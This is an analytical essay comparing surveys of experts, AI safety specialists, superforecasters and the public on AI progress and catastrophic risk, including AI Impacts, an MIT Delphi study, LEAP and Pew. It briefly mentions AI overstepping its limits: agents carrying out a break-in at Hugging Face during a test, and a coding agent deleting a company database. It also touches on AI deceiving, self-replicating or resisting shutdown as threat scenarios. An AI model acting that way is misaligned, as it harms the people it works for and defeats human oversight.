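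AI Impacts doubts that its participants meant a risk as small as one in a million. Someone who believed that and felt obliged to enter a whole percentage would presumably write 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very capable machines also gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of the other participants. If comparing AI with other rare dangers lowered estimates, one would expect these researchers to give lower ones.

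These replies make it unlikely that people who answer 5% really mean one in a million. But many people may still have no settled estimate and choose whatever looks small on the scale they are given, such as 5 on a scale from 0 to 100 or one in a million on a scale of lightning-strike odds.

### The dispute over who answered

Critics suspect that people worried about AI were more likely to respond, since 85% of those invited did not take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because too many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do work for strangers who email her. She suspects that people who get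 less email, who tend to be junior, reply more often. She also objects that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

AI Impacts has good answers to much of this criticism. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey this large. Seniority made little difference to the estimates. AI Impacts' best evidence comes from participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5%, and people who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to join a survey to campaign about it.

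Women and people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who took their first degree in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so their lower response rate reduced the overall estimate.

On the five-outcome question, 58% of participants gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. If fewer than about 49% of the researchers who did not take part would have done the same, the median for everyone contacted would drop below 5%. That nine-point difference is not huge, so the exact median is less secure than AI Impacts suggests. But such estimates would be rare in the field only if the difference were enormous. Even if the share among nonparticipants were half that among participants, about a third of all the researchers contacted would still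 put the chance at 5% or more.

Critics also object to the questions themselves. Dietterich points out that some questions require people to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. This applies to the five-outcome question but not to the other three, on which researchers gave at least as high a risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how AI would cause it. He fears that such vague talk distracts from urgent problems that AI is already causing. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers that at least one survey should cover whether AI researchers think there is a danger of extinction. AI Impacts adds that half the participants answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction.

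Open Philanthropy, a foundation that partly funded the survey, has ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risk from AI seriously. AI Impacts replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that it spent much of the money on payments meant to reduce bias. Neither point proves that the framing is neutral, but the questions and anonymised answers are public, so readers can check them for bias.

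Dietterich's more damaging criticism is that most participants were probably not doing a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts' best defence against the charge of bias is that people who had barely thought about the matter gave the same median as everyone else. But this lends some support to Dietterich's criticism, because it suggests that careful thought can't have had much effect on the median. The survey is better evidence that researchers don't rule out disaster than that the probability of disaster is near 5%.

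### Specialists in AI risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed people who work on AI's risks rather than on AI in general. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The team, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds.

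Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The team emailed experts it had identified, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached people through professional networks and posted a form for anyone to nominate themselves. It could track responses only for the first two methods, which produced 163 participants from 826 invitations, a rate of 20%. The other two methods produced about 40% of the panel, with no known response rate. Only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company.

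The experts considered 24 risks, and each rated only those within their own expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this first for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments keep their existing practices but add no further measures against AI's risks, and then for "pragmatic mitigations", in which both make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

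"Catastrophic" harm here could fall far short of extinction. It meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse or a total surveillance state. These thresholds cover very different events. A million deaths from an engineered virus would be among the worst disasters in living memory, while an expert who added up losses of $20 billion a year would reach the financial threshold in five years. The team first set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

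Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, for "dangerous capabilities". This covers AI with abilities such as deception, weapons design or spreading copies of itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, from misaligned AI or from an accident. Mitigations reduced the leading risks by between about 40% and 60%:

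| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |

Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

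If the experts are right, ordinary measures would help a lot but still leave a risk that few other industries would tolerate. However, the study didn't examine which measures would work, and it didn't define "pragmatic", so each expert imagined a different set of policies. The scenario also assumes that companies and governments act, when competition is a major reason to expect they won't. That assumption may explain why the estimate for an AI race fell so far, because it largely rules out a race.

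Combining the 24 figures would be a mistake because many of the risks overlap, and a single disaster could count under several of them. An AI that helped someone make a bioweapon, for example, would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, but the experts made no such estimate.

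Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the likely biases. Experts who volunteer for a study of AI risk are probably more worried than those who don't, and limiting them to their own subjects may have increased this bias. Only 34 people claimed expertise on environmental harm, and they presumably already thought it important. Other studies have found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

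The comments also show that some experts read the categories loosely. One counted casualties from AI-assisted drones in Ukraine as harm already caused by dangerous capabilities. Another, who was more worried about loss of control, expected AI to reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours by 2030, and called this a conservative forecast. At the recent pace of doubling every four months, the 50% time horizon would have passed 40 hours by about September 2026, although completing such tasks reliably is harder than completing them half the time.

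### Leaders in AI safety

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine people put the probability at 70% or more.

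The question did not mention AI, so the answers include other causes, such as nuclear war. It also did not define disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another asked how much control most people have over their own lives even now.

These 59 people had built careers on the belief that such risks deserve attention, so they do not represent AI experts in general. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook and then given them essays by its best-known advocates. The organisers accepted that the group was selective but doubted that the essays had changed many minds, since many people had probably answered before seeing them.

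The experts' disagreements are more informative than their median estimate. Many AI safety researchers hope to hand much of alignment research to AI itself, so that work on controlling the next generation of systems keeps pace with their development. At the summit, some considered this automated alignment research a workable strategy. Others asked whether it was a plan or just a prediction of what AI companies would do anyway, and whether it differed at all from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

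The field's main idea for aligning much more capable systems is to have AI do the research. To count as a plan, it would have to include how people will check that research, and what they will do if the checks fail or capabilities run ahead. If the field's leaders can't agree whether it does, that supports the claim that nobody yet has a reliable plan, at least for loss of control. Such disagreement is also better evidence than a high estimate of risk, because people inclined to worry have less reason to doubt their own side's solutions than to give high estimates.

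Despite these high estimates, the group leaned slightly, on average, towards devoting less of the field's resources to the danger of misaligned AI taking over, while 43 of the 59 wanted more devoted to the danger of people using AI to seize power. The lean towards devoting less to misaligned AI came almost entirely from those who expected AGI after 2032. AGI here meant AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the group's median date for a 50% chance of it was 2033.

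### Why the figures differ

The three surveys did not ask the same question:

| Survey | Who answered | What would have to happen | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | AI risk specialists | Dangerous AI capabilities cause a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or equivalent harm | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
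| Summit survey, 2026 | AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

Some of the gap between the first two rows comes from comparing a median with a mean. Suppose five people put a risk at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, the same as the figures for the AI researchers. The mean is higher because it depends on the size of every estimate, including the 65%, while the median is the middle one. Since Saeri and colleagues report means, the fair comparison is between 16.2% and 21.5%.

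The shorter time span should make the specialists' estimate lower. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century comes to about 0.26% in any five years, and the specialists' figure for dangerous capabilities is more than 80 times that. Unless they expect nearly all the danger to come at once, most of the difference must come from who answered and what counted as a catastrophe. The threshold for a catastrophe can greatly affect estimates on its own. Saeri and colleagues note that in forecasting tournaments that set it at about 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

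Selection effects are easiest to see when different groups answer nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event about the danger, using a version of AI Impacts' general question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are plainly not typical, though slightly different wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain some of the gap.

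Other surveys of researchers have produced lower estimates. In a 2019 survey of people who had published at two of the same conferences, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%, based on 524 replies from 2,652 invitations. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This result indicates much less worry only if the other 64% thought such a catastrophe close to impossible, since an event with a 5% chance is also plausible.

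Selection explains why groups disagree, but not which of them is right. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to become safety specialists, which raises the specialists' estimates of the risk. People with that view may also be less likely to build AI for a living, and those who do build it have salaries and reputations at stake, which lowers AI researchers' estimates. Asking several groups identical questions, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does, removes differences in wording but does not show which group to believe.

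Agreement doesn't prove much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to AI Impacts' general question. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. These answers don't amount to 241 independent expert opinions, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably included reports of the survey Kauk compared them with, and developers further shaped what they say about such topics. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations.

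### Experts who put the risk near zero

Averages don't show why some people think extinction from AI is hardly worth considering. Some doubt that AI will ever become capable enough. Dietterich notes that machines able to outperform people at every task may never exist, and without them the more extreme scenarios would not begin. This argument has weakened since he made it in 2024. Systems that complete 12-hour programming tasks are still a long way from doing everything, but they are much closer than the systems of 2024 were.

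Other experts think AI lacks a motive to cause harm. In the Delphi study, one argued that any harm would happen because of human values imprinted on a model, "not because AI has its own goals", and some thought the danger implausible with current kinds of AI. Many AI researchers share part of this doubt. AI Impacts asked them how likely some advanced systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043, and taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median estimate below 50%.

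Another participant in the Delphi study replied that an AI can do damage without inner desires. The participant argued that a programming agent that deletes a company's database while working through its own list of subtasks is pursuing a goal in the only sense that matters, and that the same mistake with a national aviation database would cause mayhem. The example shows that harm does not require human-like goals, but it is weaker evidence that the harm would be permanent or global, because people can restore a database.

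A third view accepts that AI will go wrong but expects many limited failures. One Delphi participant predicted a growing number of narrow systems, each optimising something like profit or the running of a power grid, which would cause a lot of economic and social damage but make a single disaster less likely. Van Erven makes a related complaint that nobody specifies the mechanism by which a badly behaved program would end humanity. For that to happen, something would have to defeat every attempt to switch the program off, and sceptics want to know what that would be.

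Moderate doubt about each step is enough to produce a very low estimate. Suppose extinction requires that vastly capable AI is built, that it acts against people's intentions, that nobody can stop it, and that the result is permanent catastrophe. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%. Giving each step 50% produces about 6%, close to the median AI researcher's estimate, and 70% produces 24%, close to the median safety leader's. Much of the disagreement about the total could therefore come from less extreme differences about the individual steps.

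The method can also understate the risk. Dividing a danger into more steps tends to lower the final estimate, because people rarely give any step a chance near 100%, even when it would almost certainly follow from the one before. For example, an AI capable enough to resist being switched off might also be capable enough to make the damage permanent. A list of steps also covers only one route to disaster, so a small product doesn't show that the overall risk is small if there are several other routes.

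Some experts trust companies not to release dangerous systems. One Delphi participant thought AI able to form its own goals might already exist in private testing, but did not expect companies to release it. However, agents in a controlled test carried out the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which is a reason not to rely on companies withholding such systems.

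## The same questions put to experts, forecasters and the public

Opinion polls are hard to compare with expert surveys. They usually differ in wording and answer options, and are often conducted years apart, so these differences alone could produce a gap between the public and the experts. A better test of a gap in awareness is to ask everyone the same question in the same month, with the same background facts. Any remaining gap comes either from what people believe or from how the researchers recruited them. If the question has a date and a clear rule for settling it, events will eventually show which group was right.

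### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The fullest attempt to put the same questions to all three groups is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel about once a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, called waves. At least one of them drew answers from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public also took part.

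Each wave has five or six forecasting questions. Panelists see past data and the exact rule for settling each question, then give their forecasts and write down their reasons. On many questions they give a range as well as a central estimate. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year. There are also prizes for accuracy, scored so that people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. Panelists give the surveys far more thought than an ordinary opinion poll gets. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29.

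The experts are still volunteers. Murphy and colleagues drew up lists of about 4,000 people, including highly cited researchers, company staff and think-tank analysts, and 280 of them (7%) took part, about half the response rate of AI Impacts' survey. The rest of the panel joined in other ways, such as through recommendations from people already invited. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of respondents but 14% of the original list, while staff of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of the list. Giving underrepresented groups more weight hardly changed the results. But weighting only corrects for traits the team measured, and they didn't measure interest in forecasting AI.

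### How far apart the groups are

The first three waves contained 68 forecasts whose answers clearly indicated faster or slower progress. The public predicted significantly less progress than the experts in 71% of them and significantly more in 21%. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The median expert also expected self-driving cars to account for 20% of ride-hailing trips that year, compared with 12% for the median member of the public.

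These gaps are real but modest. When a randomly chosen expert and member of the public give different answers, the expert predicts faster progress about 58% of the time. Experts also disagree widely among themselves. On working hours, a quarter expected 9% or less and another quarter 30% or more, so the typical public forecast falls within the range of expert forecasts, towards the cautious end.

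The broadest question asked panelists to consider three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cancer cures by itself. By contrast with the other results, the public gave this scenario a higher figure than the experts did, 26% compared with 23%, though critics have since found a serious flaw in the question.

Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's designers, and his colleagues found something similar in a separate study. They put the same questions to 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 52 AI experts from industry and policy. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the AI experts and the public both thought rapid progress somewhat more likely than the superforecasters did. Perhaps people can easily imagine dramatic advances in AI in general but stay close to today's figure when asked for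 a number.

The study's main subject was economic growth, on which the groups mostly agreed. They expected almost no extra growth if AI progress is slow, and an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year if it is moderate. They expected much larger gains if progress is rapid, but only the industry specialists expected growth above 4% a year. Klement suspects that these specialists were partly promoting their own business. He concludes that the economic impact will be moderate at best. That seems too strong, since growth near 4% would be about double what rich countries have managed over the past two decades.

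### Forecasts from spring 2026

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the first wave about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. Respondents answered on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver modelled on the Richter scale, so each level represents a much larger impact than the last. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

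The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64 of a level. Experts now give AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8, a 24% chance of reaching level 9 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10.

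Individual forecasts changed more than the averages show. Among experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Still, METR's measure of AI capability had grown several-fold over roughly the same period, and the people with the best forecasting records changed their forecasts the most, while the public's expectations hardly changed.

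The largest gap in Wave 8 was over when AI would manage software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The question used the stricter version of METR's time horizon, which requires 80% success. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

The three groups almost agreed about the near future. They expected the 80% horizon to reach 3.5 hours (superforecasters), 3.4 hours (experts) and 3 hours (public) by the end of 2026, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already passed 3 hours before the survey closed. They differed on what would happen next. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, or ten months at the seven-month doubling time that METR measured from 2019. Taken together, a group's two answers show roughly how fast it expects the horizon to double after 2026:

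- superforecasters: every year and a half
- experts: every three years
- the public: every seven or eight years

These figures are rough because each combines the medians from two separate questions. But all three groups seem to have expected a sharp slowdown, and the public expected a near standstill. If the past trend is a fair guide, the experts also underestimated the pace, though by less.

LEAP also asked about AGI in Wave 8. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median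 year of 2047.

Experts' 2050 date for a 50% chance of AGI assumes that AGI arrives this century. They give that about an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

The heads of the AI companies expect it far sooner. In January 2025 Sam Altman predicted AGI within Donald Trump's current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. He may have had an easier definition in mind, but his forecast is still about two decades earlier than the median expert's. Experts and the public differ by only seven years on eight-hour tasks. So informed people do not share a single view that the public has failed to learn.

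### Forecasts of disaster

In the next wave, from 19 May to 10 June, panelists estimated the chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters mostly expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

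Fifty deaths is about the toll of one bad train crash, and the forecast covers almost a quarter of a century in which AI will probably spread into hospitals, vehicles and power grids. A 35% chance over that period averages under 2% a year. That figure is reasonable for someone who expects AI to remain a kind of office assistant, but not for someone who expects it to run the power grid.

If superforecasters' estimates are the standard, experts underrate this danger slightly and the public underrates it a lot. That supports the claim that people underrate AI's dangers, but only for accidents and attacks on a fairly ordinary scale.

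The estimates drop steeply for a global catastrophe, which LEAP defined as more than a tenth of the world's population dying within five years. With today's population, that means over 800 million deaths. The median expert gave these chances that AI would cause one:

| By | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

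Optimistic and pessimistic panelists agreed that speed matters because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether harm would ever reach this scale. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI.

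Much of the difference between these figures and more alarming ones comes from how much harm counts as a catastrophe. In the MIT Delphi study, specialists gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. LEAP's experts gave at most 1% for about the same date, using a threshold hundreds of times higher.

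Estimates also depend on who is asked. LEAP's experts gave a 25% chance that the smaller event, 50 deaths or $100 billion in losses, would happen by 2031 if it happened by 2050. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of the event by 2050 gives about a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi specialists' estimate was higher, even though their threshold was many more deaths or the same financial loss. Their definition also included intangible damage such as the collapse of democracy, which may explain part of the difference, but they were probably also more worried than LEAP's experts.

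LEAP's figures for 2100 are closer to those from AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years. But LEAP defines a global catastrophe only by deaths, so it would not count a government using AI to take permanent control of the world if few people were killed in the process.

In answer to a separate question, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, authoritarian rule would spread by 2040 to two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies. The panel thought this much more likely than AI killing a tenth of humanity by then, so its death forecasts alone don't show the full extent of its concern.

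### Expecting less and worrying more

In 2024 the Pew Research Center put matching questions to 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. About half of the public (51%) felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts. The public figure was nearly the same in June 2026, at 52%.

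This looks odd beside LEAP's results. The public expects weaker AI and fewer disasters than the experts do, yet it is more worried and less hopeful. The difference between LEAP and Pew's samples can't explain this away, because most of the puzzle appears within LEAP itself:

| LEAP, 2026 | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
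| Chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| Expect AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

Superforecasters rate a serious accident or attack as more likely than experts or the public do, and they are also the most hopeful about AI's overall effect. The public thinks such an event least likely and is the least hopeful. This makes sense if both answers depend on how powerful and widespread people expect AI to become. A person who thinks AI will soon help run hospitals will expect it to save many patients and eventually kill some. Three group averages can't prove that individuals reason this way, but they show that expecting disasters and expecting an overall benefit can go together.

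The public's lower hopes seem to come largely from expecting fewer benefits. In Wave 8, 73% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public, and 58% of experts thought it would make people better at making difficult decisions, compared with 37% of the public. Neither group expected much benefit for forming meaningful relationships, and nearly equal shares, 68% of experts and 67% of the public, thought AI would make people worse at it.

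Many of the harms people fear also don't require very capable AI. A clinic can replace its receptionist with a chatbot that does the job worse but costs less. The receptionist can therefore reasonably worry about losing the job next year, even if they believe AI won't manage a full day's programming until 2037. In Pew's survey, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts.

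Pew found that 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. The experts work on AI, so many of them are right about themselves. They may also be right about AI's effect on the country, even if a receptionist who doesn't expect to benefit is right about her own prospects.

LEAP's panelists have some of the same doubts. Wave 10, held in June and July 2026, was about AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, compared with 79 now. Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would fall from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 500,000 by 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. The public's forecasts for these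 diseases went in the same direction but differed less between slow and rapid progress, so the public seems to think that the speed of AI progress matters less.

Yet most groups expected people to be hardly any happier. The world's average life satisfaction was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and the typical forecast for 2040 was about 5.5 or 5.6 whatever AI does. Many panelists doubted that rich and poor would share the gains, and some predicted a crisis of purpose as machines took over people's work. People asked in a survey whether AI's effect will be "positive" must each decide how to weigh a longer life against these concerns.

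None of this explains why a third of Americans told one pollster in October that the risk of human extinction was high, but that result is compatible with the median of 35% that LEAP's public participants gave for a much smaller disaster. Half of those participants gave more than 35%, some presumably far more, and someone thinking about extinction might call even a 10% risk "high".

The two comparisons support a narrower version of the claim that most people do not see where AI is heading. Most people expect AI to be less capable than experts do, and they think serious accidents are less likely. But they are not complacent, and telling them that AI will be more powerful than they think would not necessarily make them more negative about it.

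### Objections to the panel

LEAP's scenario question asked experts what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose "rapid", at the end of 2030, as the best description of progress. The average answer was 23%, which LEAP's first report mistakenly presented as the average expert's chance of rapid progress by 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal shows why the two can differ.

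Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. LEAP's scoring rule penalises squared errors, so her best answer is the average share she should expect, which is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Under a rule that penalised absolute errors, her best answer would be 10%, the share she expects in the likelier case. Neither answer matches her 20% estimate of the chance of rapid progress, which is what readers want to know.

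Hardly anyone would work this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster later admitted that he had misread the question, and some panelists probably gave their own probability while others predicted a vote. The institute corrected the wording in its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended the question, arguing that a forecast of the panel's vote can be scored, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". Karger added that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepts that one bad question doesn't invalidate the rest.

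Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objects that even the "slow" scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Bouchard puts the chance of AI that capable at below 1 in 1,000. Panelists had no slower option, so they may have assumed a lot of progress. The objection looks weaker for software, where AI can already do a day's work, than for robots.

Panelists estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2100 separately for each scenario, at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, so the scenario dispute doesn't change those estimates. But combining them into one figure requires the probability of each scenario, which LEAP does not really have. Treating the 23% as the probability of rapid progress and the remaining 77% as the probability of slow progress gives 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or about 4%. That figure is a guess about what the panel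 thinks, so quoting it as the panel's forecast would be misleading.

LEAP's public sample is also unusual because most of its members had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies, some of which lasted weeks. The institute weights their answers to match the country by age, education, party and other traits, but weighting can't remove their greater interest in forecasting. The institute checked whether carelessness explained the public's lower forecasts, using 832 people whose accuracy on earlier questions it knew. The more accurate half predicted less AI progress than the other half in 28% of cases and more in 22%, so carelessness is probably not the reason.

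The comparison with Pew suggests that the sample affects hope more. Experts were about equally positive about AI's effect on the country in both surveys, at 56% in Pew's and 57.5% in LEAP's, but 17% of the public were positive in Pew's, compared with 42% in LEAP's. Different answer options may explain part of the difference in the public's answers. The passage of time probably doesn't, because national polls became more negative between the two surveys. The gap in hope between experts and ordinary Americans is probably wider than LEAP's figures suggest.

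Short summaries of LEAP can also mislead. Good Judgment, the company that supplies the superforecasters, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post on when AI would beat them at forecasting gives a very different picture from the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but its complaint is a reason to be careful with any single headline figure.

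The panel's later opinion will also settle the AGI question, since AGI counts as having arrived only when more than half the panelists agree that it exists. Experts who are slow to agree would delay the official date, so a forecaster who expects them to be slow should give a later year than the one in which she expects the technology. The panel's membership can change too. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first two waves. Murphy and colleagues use the panel to settle questions only when no outside data exist. The forecast for eight-hour tasks depends on METR's measurements, so it will be a much better test of who saw where AI was heading.

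## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Most of the informed people whose AI forecasts can now be checked expected too little progress, though some of those most worried about AI expected certain advances too soon. Few of these forecasts were about harm, so they are better evidence about AI's progress than about its dangers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The tournament began in June, and participants submitted the last forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

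The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's forecasts and arguments before giving their last answers. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

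Few people changed their minds much. After months of argument, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| What AI would have to cause | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
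| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, so their medians are rough. Forecasters could also give AI a low risk estimate and still treat it as a priority. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100, yet both they and the AI experts gave AI the largest share when asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing such risks.

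Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, so the institute asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who did it well. The best predictors gave lower estimates of the risk, which might mean they were better judges. But superforecasters beat the experts at this only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

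By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI then achieved:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
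| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad is a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened, which scores 0.95 by squared error, where lower is better. The experts did better, with a forecast of 8.6% and a score of 0.84. Both did far worse than someone who knew nothing about AI and answered 50%, who would have scored 0.25.

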